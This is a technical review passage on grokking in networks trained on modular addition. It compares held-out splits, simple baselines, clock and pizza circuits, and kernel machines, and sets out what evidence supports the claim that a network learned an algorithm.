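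Their theorem for this split covers networks with one hidden layer and every prime p from 101 upwards. They prove that, for some starting weights and training settings, the network gets every training cell right throughout a stretch of training while its held-out accuracy rises from zero to 100%. During this stretch, the training loss stays within 0.0201 of ln p, the loss of a network that gives all answers equal probability. The share of the hidden layer's variation that depends only on a + b rises by almost ten percentage points.

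The theorem assumes that the network starts with two particular groups of neurons. The first, the arithmetic core, already classifies every training cell correctly by a small margin and supports the right answers on the held-out cells. The second is active only on held-out cells and pushes them towards wrong answers. Weight decay shrinks the second group until the core determines the held-out predictions. The theorem therefore shows that held-out accuracy can rise to 100% while the training loss hardly moves, but only in a network that starts with the rule built in. The proof also needs at least 515,302 hidden neurons at p = 101. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan do not prove that training from ordinary random weights ever reaches this starting state.

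They also trained networks with 512 neurons from ordinary random weights on this split at p = 101, with 5,050 training cells and 5,151 held-out cells. After 40,000 updates, the ten networks in each of their two main settings got only 25% to 47% of the held-out cells right. Yet in all 20 runs, a separate output layer fitted to the training cells got every held-out cell right. The hidden layer had learned features that extend to the rest of the table, but the network's own output layer, which trained very slowly in these settings, had not yet learned to use them.

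These runs differed from ordinary grokking because the refitted output layer began to improve when the networks had only 76% to 84% of their training cells right, and between 2 and 14 training cells were still wrong at the end. Every network's own held-out accuracy was below all the usual thresholds.

The runs also qualify the failure of the Recursive Feature Machine, the kernel method that scored close to zero on splits that keep mirror pairs together. The split in these runs keeps them together too, because −1 is a square modulo 101 (10² = 100), so b − a and a − b are either both squares or both not. Although the network had separate weights for its two slots, its features came to support correct answers on the whole held-out set, including the diagonal cells that the kernel method got wrong, so the symmetry does not stop this kind of network from learning useful features.

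The same definition gives a very different test at primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. For these primes, −1 is not a square, so exactly one cell of each mirror pair is in the training set. At p = 31, a network that memorized the training cells and ignored order would get 465 of the 496 held-out cells right, or 94%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan searched at p = 31 and found no settings for this split that met their joint criterion for a flat loss and late generalization. They attribute this to the settings they tried.

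### Splits that remove digit rules

Ordinary decimal addition shows how much a structured split can change the score of a simple, fixed method. The digit-by-digit baseline in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* has only 200 rules to learn, one for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry (10 × 10 × 2), and a random 80% of the two-digit sums contains them all. The table shows the baseline's accuracy on several splits, both when it can swap the operands and when it can't.

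| Held-out sums | Observed rules only | Rules and swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sums with certain pairs of units digits | 0.000 | 0.850 |
| Sums with certain combinations of tens digits and carry | 0.000 | 0.701 |
| Sums with a sustained chain of carries | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sums with one order of the operands missing | 0.091 | 1.000 |

The baseline fails on the units-pair split because the training set contains none of the rules needed for the held-out sums. Swapping helps on this split because a rule for 3 and 8 also covers 8 and 3. A network that matched the baseline's perfect score on the random split might have learned only the 200 rules.

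The same work tests whether networks that have seen every rule can apply those rules to longer numbers. Small transformers trained on all 10,000 two-digit sums got 92% of them right, averaged over five seeds. They got only 0.02% right on three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, and 0.08% on training sums rewritten with a leading zero on each number, such as 049 + 007 instead of 49 + 07. Much of the failure therefore came from the change in digit positions. Training on both ways of writing the sums raised accuracy on the rewritten sums to 44%, but left accuracy on genuine three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds at zero.

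More targeted training corrected many of the remaining errors. Larger models trained on selected three-digit examples correctly answered 66% of the hardest sums, which carry into the thousands. Adding examples that targeted errors in the tens digit raised this to 82%.

Some of this doesn't apply to modular tables with one symbol per number. Their cells share no digits or column rules, and there is no equivalent of a three-digit test, because at a fixed modulus the table already contains every possible input, and a larger modulus would be a different operation. But researchers can still run simple baselines on a split before training any network. These could include looking up the answer with the operands swapped, filling in cells by elimination, and, for a composite modulus, learning the answer's remainder modulo only one factor. If such a baseline scores highly on a split, a network's high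 score on that split can't show whether it learned addition or the baseline's method.

### Whether any learner could have succeeded

When a network fails on a structured split, one can object that the test was impossible because the training and test cells came from different distributions and nothing in the training set determined the correct outputs in the hidden region. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, writing that on an unseen part of the domain, "all bets are off". They study the extreme case, in which a learner fits all inputs outside a hidden region perfectly and is then tested inside it. Its outputs there depend entirely on which of the many functions that fit the training data it tends to learn.

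One of their examples is, in effect, addition mod 2 with one cell hidden. If we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, the answer to a + b is the product of the two inputs. The training set leaves out inputs in which both are −1, which is the cell 1 + 1 = 0. Transformers trained on the other three combinations learned something very close to

x₀ + x₁ − 1,

which is right on all three but gives −3 instead of +1 on the hidden one. Abbe and colleagues explain this as a preference for polynomials of low degree, since a sum has degree 1 and a product has degree 2. They prove the preference for some simpler models and observe it in transformers.

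The error can also be read as a failure to wrap around. In terms of the original numbers, the network learned the function 1 − 2(a + b) with ordinary addition. The hidden cell is the only one in the table where the sum wraps, so the network had no example of wrapping. A modular network that scores each answer separately has no numerical scale to extend in this way and would probably make different errors.

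We can construct a case in which the reply is exactly right for a larger modulus. Suppose the training set consists of row 0 and column 0, which is 193 cells at p = 97. These cells connect all the operands, so they determine the table if every answer has the form x_a + y_b. But they also fit the operation

a + b + kab mod p

for every k from 0 to p − 1, because the last term vanishes when a or b is 0. On each hidden cell, these p operations give p different answers. Any learner, however good, therefore averages exactly 1/p over them, and a failure on addition shows only that it preferred another operation. A network could even fit these cells by copying whichever operand is not 0. Making row 1 visible as well rules out every k except 0, so the reply loses force as the visible part of the table grows.

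A method can still work in practice when its training and test distributions differ. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) examines a method for learning to add many numbers, in which the model trains on lists containing many zeros and is tested on uniformly drawn lists. With eight operands and modulus 113, 93% of the test lists contain no zeros. The paper proves that errors on such lists cause a gap between training and test error that remains however well the model does in training. It still describes the method as effective, because without easier examples even the training loss does not fall within a practical amount of computation.

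A few examples from the missing region can also be enough for a network to generalize. In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify artificial data in which each class consisted of several clusters. When the clusters were equally far apart and the training set lacked one of them, test accuracy stalled below its best level. When the training set included that cluster at 1% of the normal rate, the networks generalized, long after they had fitted the training data. In a second data set, clusters of the same class lay close together, and the networks generalized late even with some clusters missing. The researchers attribute this to information leaking from neighbouring clusters.

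Cells in a modular table have no such distances between them, but the comparison is still useful. When a rectangle is hidden, visible cells with the same operands provide information about the hidden cells. When only two blocks are visible, their cells don't determine the shift between the blocks, but restoring a single cell, such as 0 + 3 = 3, would determine it.

Carvalho and colleagues go further and argue that a difference between the training and test distributions is a key factor behind grokking. In their view, small training sets matter because they create this difference. Modular addition is hard to explain this way, because networks grok it on random splits, where the training and held-out cells differ only by chance.

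Researchers therefore have to check the reply for each split. It is strongest for two visible blocks and a network with separate slot weights. It fails for the split based on squares at p = 101, because an output layer fitted only to the training cells got every held-out cell right. For a hidden rectangle, researchers could restore 1, 10 and 100 of the hidden cells to the training set and score the network on the others. As a control, they could instead add the same number of visible cells. If a few restored cells help far more than the control, the network could already combine most of what it needed and lacked only a link to the hidden region.

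## Whether filling in the missing cells counts as learning an algorithm

With enough data and training time, a network fills in the held-out cells of a random split almost perfectly, and studies usually take this as evidence that it has learned to add. Written out, the argument is:

1. The network never trained on the held-out cells.
2. A network that had only stored a list of its training answers would score at chance on those cells.
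3. This network scores close to 100% on them.
4. Therefore, it has learned the rule.

Zhao's mod 5 example is a textbook version of this argument.

### Checking each step

At p = 113 with a random 30% split, every operand and every answer appears dozens of times in the training set. For a held-out cell such as 50 + 70 = 7, the network has trained on both operands and the answer in other cells, but never on this combination.

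Researchers use the held-out scores to choose settings such as weight decay, but this passes on very little information about the held-out answers. Picking the best of 1,000 settings conveys at most 10 bits, and specifying one answer out of 113 takes nearly 7 bits, so tuning can't supply thousands of correct answers.

A network that has memorized its training cells scores at chance on the missing ones only if it treats (a, b) and (b, a) as different entries. Treating them as the same entry still gives an accuracy of only about f, the fraction of cells in the training set.

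The near-perfect score is the best-supported part of the argument, because the test usually covers every held-out cell. Networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 40% to 90% of the table got fewer than one in 2,000 held-out cells wrong.

These statements rule out a stored list. The conclusion also requires that only the rule can score near 100%, which is false.

### Procedures between a list and a rule

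One procedure fills in the missing cells by comparing symbols, without doing any addition. It uses a property of all group tables, which include the tables for modular addition and for combining permutations. If two rectangles in such a table have the same symbols in three matching corners, they also have the same symbol in the fourth.

In the small table for p = 5, for example, the cell 4 + 1 is missing. It belongs to a rectangle whose other three corners are in the training set, and a second rectangle matches it:

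| Corner | Rows 2 and 4, columns 1 and 3 | Rows 1 and 3, columns 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Top right | 2 + 3 = 0 | 1 + 4 = 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 + 3 = 2 | 3 + 4 = 2 |
| Bottom left | 4 + 1 = ? | 3 + 2 = 0 |

The missing answer must be 0. *Reconstruction of group multiplication tables by quadrangle criterion* proves that, for any group with n > 3 elements, this method can restore up to n − 1 missing cells, wherever they are. It can't restore a whole missing row, because every rectangle through a missing cell needs a known cell in the same row.

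A random split removes many more than n − 1 cells but scatters them. At p = 97 with 30% of the table in training, a held-out cell has on average about 96³ × 0.3⁷, or 193, pairs of matching rectangles in which all seven other corners are known. One pass through the table therefore fills in nearly every missing cell. Elimination, which completes the small table, can't start here because about 48 answers remain possible in a typical held-out cell.

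The table below compares several procedures on this split.

| Procedure | What it assumes | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a stored list | nothing | about 1% |
| Look up the list in either order | a + b = b + a | about 30% |
| Match rectangles | the table belongs to a group | practically 100% |
| Chain equations | answers have the form x_a + y_b | practically 100% |
| Copy along stripes | (a, b) and (a + 1, b − 1) have the same answer | practically 100% |

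Chaining equations still uses modular addition, because every step adds and subtracts answers mod p. Copying along stripes requires no addition of answers, but it assumes most of the rule from the start, so it needs only one training cell per answer to label each stripe. Matching rectangles assumes the least of the three, and it would complete a table for combining permutations just as well.

Memorized answers to small tasks can also be combined to solve a larger one. Ootani split a composite task of the kind (a·b + c·d) mod 10 into sub-tasks and trained a separate model on each. The combined models generalized in all ten seeds, while a single model trained on the same amount of data failed in all ten. Ootani attributes this to memorization of the sub-tasks, whose inputs the training data could cover densely. Similarly, a person who has memorized the multiplication and addition tables mod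 10, with 100 cells each, can answer all 10,000 composite inputs.

Near-perfect accuracy on a random split therefore shows that a network uses some regularity of the table beyond how swapping the operands affects the answer. Identifying that regularity requires looking inside the network.

### A circuit that adds with waves

The best evidence that networks learn an algorithm comes from Nanda and colleagues, who worked out how their transformer adds after training on 30% of the table for p = 113. The network places the numbers on circles and adds by rotation. Their main network uses five circles, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency k, the number n sits kn steps around, where 113 steps make a full turn.

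Take 50 + 70, which is 120, or 7 mod 113. The network finds the answer in three stages.

1. The embedding turns each operand into the sines and cosines of its positions. At frequency 14, 50 sits at step 22 and 70 at step 76.
2. The attention and hidden layers multiply these values and combine the products, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. The result is the position of the sum, which at frequency 14 is step 98.
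3. The output layer compares that position with the position of every possible answer. The number 7 also sits at step 98. For each answer c, the score is a weighted sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), one per frequency.

For c = 7, all five cosines equal 1, so with equal weights they total 5. The next-highest total is about 2.6, for the answers 23 and 104. The network doesn't have to check whether the sum of the inputs exceeds 112, because angles repeat after a full turn.

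This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Such a fit could still miss what the network depends on, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with simple polynomials in sines and cosines of a single frequency, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

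These interventions count against rectangle matching and every other procedure that uses stored training answers. A memorized list of irregularly placed cells should be spread over thousands of wave components, so removing all but a few should damage it, but removing them improved the network's predictions.

Four more networks with different seeds used the same method, each with three or four frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found variants of it in every network that generalized under weight decay, including those trained on 40% to 90% of the table. The fit was poorer in some cases. With training on 80% of the table, the two frequencies they identified accounted for only 64% of the variance in the scores, although accuracy was above 99.95%.

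*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that filling in the missing cells counts as learning an algorithm, using a network trained on 60% of the table for the same modulus. It argues that a mapping between the network's internal activity and the numbers determines that the network is computing addition mod 113 and not some other transformation. The argument therefore depends on the network's internal representations as well as its held-out score.

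### How much of a list remains

The circuit still stores a list, because the embedding has a separate entry for each of the 113 symbols. Training has replaced a list of thousands of sums with a list of 113 positions and a way to combine them. The network has about 227,000 weights for a table of 12,769 cells, so it had room for the longer list.

The domain is also closed, since the training and test sets together cover every possible input and the embedding has no entry for a new symbol. One could argue that the network has learned everything there is to learn, because addition mod 113 has no other operands. But people often use "algorithm" for a procedure that handles inputs of any size, such as adding long numbers column by column. Testing on a two-operand table can't show whether a network has learned such a procedure, and the small transformers that learned two-digit sums failed almost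 completely on three-digit ones.

How much this matters depends on what "algorithm" means. The wave circuit qualifies if an algorithm only has to compute answers from a compact description. If an algorithm has to work on inputs that the training set could not have covered, neither the circuit nor the score is enough to show whether the network learned one.

### Different circuits behind the same score

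Networks that fill in the same table can use different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on 80% of the table for p = 59 and compared runs that reached 100% held-out accuracy. Some used rotation, as Nanda and colleagues' network did, and others used a different method. Zhong and colleagues call rotation the clock and the other method the pizza.

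The pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two operands. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 mod 12, and their midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by checking which line the midpoint is on.

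When two numbers are on opposite sides of the dial, their midpoint doesn't identify their sum. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but near-opposites have midpoints close to the centre, where small errors matter. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain differences between the operands. With three circles, its accuracy was above 90%.

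The two methods give different formulas for the score of answer c. With w = 2πk/p, they are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

For single circles of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. A formula for the wrong circuit can fit fairly well, so a researcher who tests only one formula may accept it too easily.

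Which circuit a network used depended on its architecture. Networks with fixed, uniform attention tended to use the pizza circuit, while those with ordinary attention tended to use the clock circuit. Wider networks were more likely to use the pizza circuit. The held-out score did not show which circuit a network used.

Many networks also fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers met Zhong and colleagues' criterion for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The criterion is strict because it requires almost all the variation in the four main directions of the embedding to follow single waves. Some of the networks that failed it may therefore have imperfect circles. Others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. Ootani's 11,856-parameter model also generalizes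 without a clean circle in its digit embeddings, though with a modulus of 10 or less.

The clock and the pizza are both ways of adding, so the difference between them doesn't support the claim that these networks memorized. It does undermine the narrower inference that a network with a perfect score must have learned one particular algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes that the different circuits share one abstract algorithm, in which case they would differ only in detail.

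### A kernel machine that keeps its training cells

A more serious difficulty for the argument is a method that fills in the table while keeping every training cell. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) studies this method, the Recursive Feature Machine, a kernel machine that updates its similarities in rounds. It generalizes on modular arithmetic, although Mallinar and colleagues noted in a 2025 talk on the same work that kernel machines with ordinary similarities don't.

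At p = 61, the model fitted the training set perfectly in every round, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds before rising to 100%. Over those rounds, its feature matrix gradually developed stripes. The stripes come from circulant blocks, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, so each entry depends only on the difference between the two operands it links. Neural networks trained on half of the same table developed the same pattern.

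The researchers then skipped feature learning. They filled a circulant block with random numbers, used it to transform the inputs, and trained an ordinary kernel machine with fixed similarities. This machine generalized and did better than the one that learned its features.

A short calculation suggests why random numbers are enough. For cells (a, b) and (a′, b′), the block contributes r(a − b′) + r(a′ − b) to the similarity, where r gives a random number for each difference. If the cells have the same sum, a − b′ equals a′ − b, so the same random number appears twice. A kernel that squares this total gives cells with equal sums a higher similarity, on average, than cells with different sums.

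This machine has a stored list and a similarity measure that someone designed to have the shift symmetry of addition. The lower bound by Mohamadi and colleagues on learning with fixed similarities doesn't apply to it, because the bound assumes that the method treats all renamings of the symbols alike, and random circulant features don't.

However, this machine is hard to separate sharply from the wave circuit. Sines and cosines are the patterns that a circulant matrix only scales and shifts, so using circulant features amounts to representing the numbers as waves. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features computes the same function as the Fourier algorithm for subtraction. They conjecture that random circulant features work for a similar reason. The same behaviour can therefore count as looking up similar cells or as adding with waves, depending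 on the level of description.

They also point out that infinitely many functions fit the entire table. The table's inputs are one-hot vectors, but a network also accepts vectors in between, such as an equal blend of 3 and 4, for which addition mod p doesn't define a correct answer.

### Whether the circuit evidence needs held-out cells

Researchers can identify a circuit without holding out any cells. Gromov's explicit solution involves no training set, and the theorem on circulant features assumes training on the full table. Nanda and colleagues broke their network's scores down into waves, which also required the scores on all 12,769 cells.

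One of their tests uses only the training cells. They remove the five key frequencies from the scores and measure how much worse the network does on those cells. This should hardly affect a network that relies on a memorized list, but one that relies on the waves should fail. In the main run, the network had memorized its training set by about 1,400 passes. From then until about 9,400, it depended more and more on the waves by this measure, while its loss on the held-out cells stayed flat. Someone judging by held-out accuracy at pass 5,000 would have concluded that the network had memorized, although much of the circuit was already forming.

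*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports a more extreme case, in which networks trained on data with so many wrong answers that they scored only 0.40%. The researchers extracted each neuron's phases, which give the starting points of its waves for the two operands and the answer. They then built idealized networks from these phases, which scored 95.8%. The researchers conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. The phases must contain real information about addition, but the researchers supplied the clean waves and the way of combining them, so the original networks did not have a working adder.

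*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses held-out cells to check a description of a circuit. At p = 31, a formula made of cosines of a + b − c, fitted to the network's scores on the training pairs alone, got every held-out pair right in every seed under two learning rules. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the formula depends on the operands only through their sum, so the researchers had built in most of the rule before fitting it. The number of frequencies needed to recover 95% of the network's accuracy is more informative. It averaged 6.7 with standard training and 9.3 with the other learning rule. Only 15 frequencies exist at p = 31, so neither circuit is very sparse.

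Researchers may also miss a circuit because they put the numbers in the wrong order. Networks trained on multiplication seem to use all frequencies when researchers break down their weights into waves with the numbers in their usual order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead orders the numbers as powers of a single number, which turns multiplication into addition. In that order, the same embeddings are sparse and the neurons form clean groups by frequency.

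The split still affects which circuit training produces, or whether one forms at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training won't necessarily find waves just because they can represent addition. It traces the selection of frequencies to statistics of the training distribution. So a circuit is evidence about one trained network and doesn't show whether other splits would produce it.

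### Sums with too many inputs to tabulate

Adding more numbers to the sum eventually makes the table too large to cover, but doesn't immediately make held-out accuracy more informative. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) trained a network to add four numbers mod 11, using half of the 14,641 possible inputs. Four different numbers can appear in 24 orders, and a random 50% split almost always puts at least one of those orders in the training set. A lookup table of the training sums that ignores order would score about 99.5% on the held-out inputs. The network's weights, which became periodic as it generalized, are better evidence that it learned an algorithm.

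Memorization is no longer a realistic explanation when a network adds 16 numbers. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add 16 numbers mod 257. There are about 4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and they estimate that training used a share of about 3 × 10⁻³¹. On 100,000 new inputs, 99.8% of the answers were off by no more than 0.5% of the modulus, compared with 1.3% for a baseline, which is close to the rate expected from guessing. The networks improved gradually, without grokking.

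The scores rule out memorization, but they don't show that the network learned exact addition, because answers within a set tolerance count as correct. At modulus 257, an answer that is off by one still passes. At the largest modulus, 974,269, the same relative tolerance allows an error of up to 4,871.

The set-up also gives the network part of the solution. Each number enters as a point on a circle, a representation that Nanda and colleagues' network had to learn. The researchers also include many training lists with zeros so that the network can learn short sums before long ones. Without these lists, the same architecture had negligible accuracy.

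The extra zeros make the training lists differ from the test lists, which *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (May 2026) criticizes as covariate shift. Such a shift can lower the score of a good method, but success despite it is stronger evidence that the network has learned a general rule. The shift is only partial here, since about 15% of the training lists for 16 numbers still draw all 16 from the full range.

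The alternative alters some of the labels but not the inputs. For a random share of the training examples, the network has to give the sum modulo a multiple of the modulus, such as 8 × 257 = 2,056. Sixteen numbers below 257 add up to 2,048 on average, which wraps about eight times at modulus 257 but only about once at 2,056. The altered labels make the task easier, but they also contain information about the ordinary sum that the original labels don't.

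The study also measures exact accuracy. The results below are for a million training lists and a million uniformly drawn test lists.

| Numbers added | Modulus | Input | Extra zeros | Auxiliary modulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31 | symbols | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| 16 | 31 | symbols | 80.7% | 98.9% |
| 16 | 97 | symbols | 1.1% | 81.9% |
| 16 | 257 | symbols | 0.4% | 21.7% |
| 16 | 257 | points on a circle | 63.8% | 99.4% |

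At modulus 257, switching from symbols to points on a circle raised the exact accuracy of the auxiliary-modulus method from 21.7% to 99.4%. Much of the success at large moduli therefore depends on a representation the researchers provided. Measured accuracy also depends heavily on the tolerance. With points on a circle and extra zeros, 92.1% of answers were off by at most 5% of the modulus, but only 63.8% were exact.

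The second row is the strongest evidence in the table that a network can learn the rule on its own. The inputs are plain symbols, only exact answers count, and the million training lists are about 10⁻¹⁸ of the possible inputs. The network has no position vectors, so it gives the same output for any ordering of a list, but fewer than one in 30,000 test lists is a reordering of a training list. The network does more than fill in a table, because it computes the sum for new combinations, but no one has tested it on new operands or on lists longer than the 16 numbers used in training.

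### Three claims and the evidence for each

"The network learned modular addition" can mean at least three different things.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It interpolates the table | High accuracy on held-out cells, well above what a stored list scores in either order |
| It represents the group structure | An account of its internal computation that fits better than rival accounts and predicts the effect of changing the network |
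| It computes the operation on new inputs | Exact accuracy on inputs that no stored list or simple extension of it could cover, with any new operands or lengths stated |

The weakest claim is that a network can fill in the table's missing cells, but even that isn't trivial. *Open Problem* (2026) proposes completing a group's table as the basic test of whether a learner can discover discrete algebraic rules, and contrasts it with matrix completion, which relies on low rank. The rows of a group's table are rearrangements of one another, so a learner can't use low rank until it finds a suitable representation, such as waves. Most grokking experiments with random splits support the claim that networks can fill in missing cells, and they do so even if the network's circuit is unexplained.

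The claim about group structure needs evidence from inside the network. For modular addition, the structure is rotation, and Nanda and colleagues' interventions provide such evidence. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends this analysis to other groups, including permutations, with matrices in place of rotations. High held-out accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for the claim. A network can contain parts of the structure and still fail on the held-out cells, and many of Zhong and colleagues' networks had perfect scores but no identified circuit.

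Testing the claim about new inputs requires a larger domain than a two-operand table. At a fixed modulus, researchers can train a network on sums of more than two numbers, as in the 16-number experiments, and test it on longer lists than any in training. They can also hold out operands if the encoding gives an unseen operand a value, as points on a circle do. A network that handled longer lists with plain symbols could not have got the structure from its input encoding. Success with points on a circle would show only that the network had learned to use a structure it was given.
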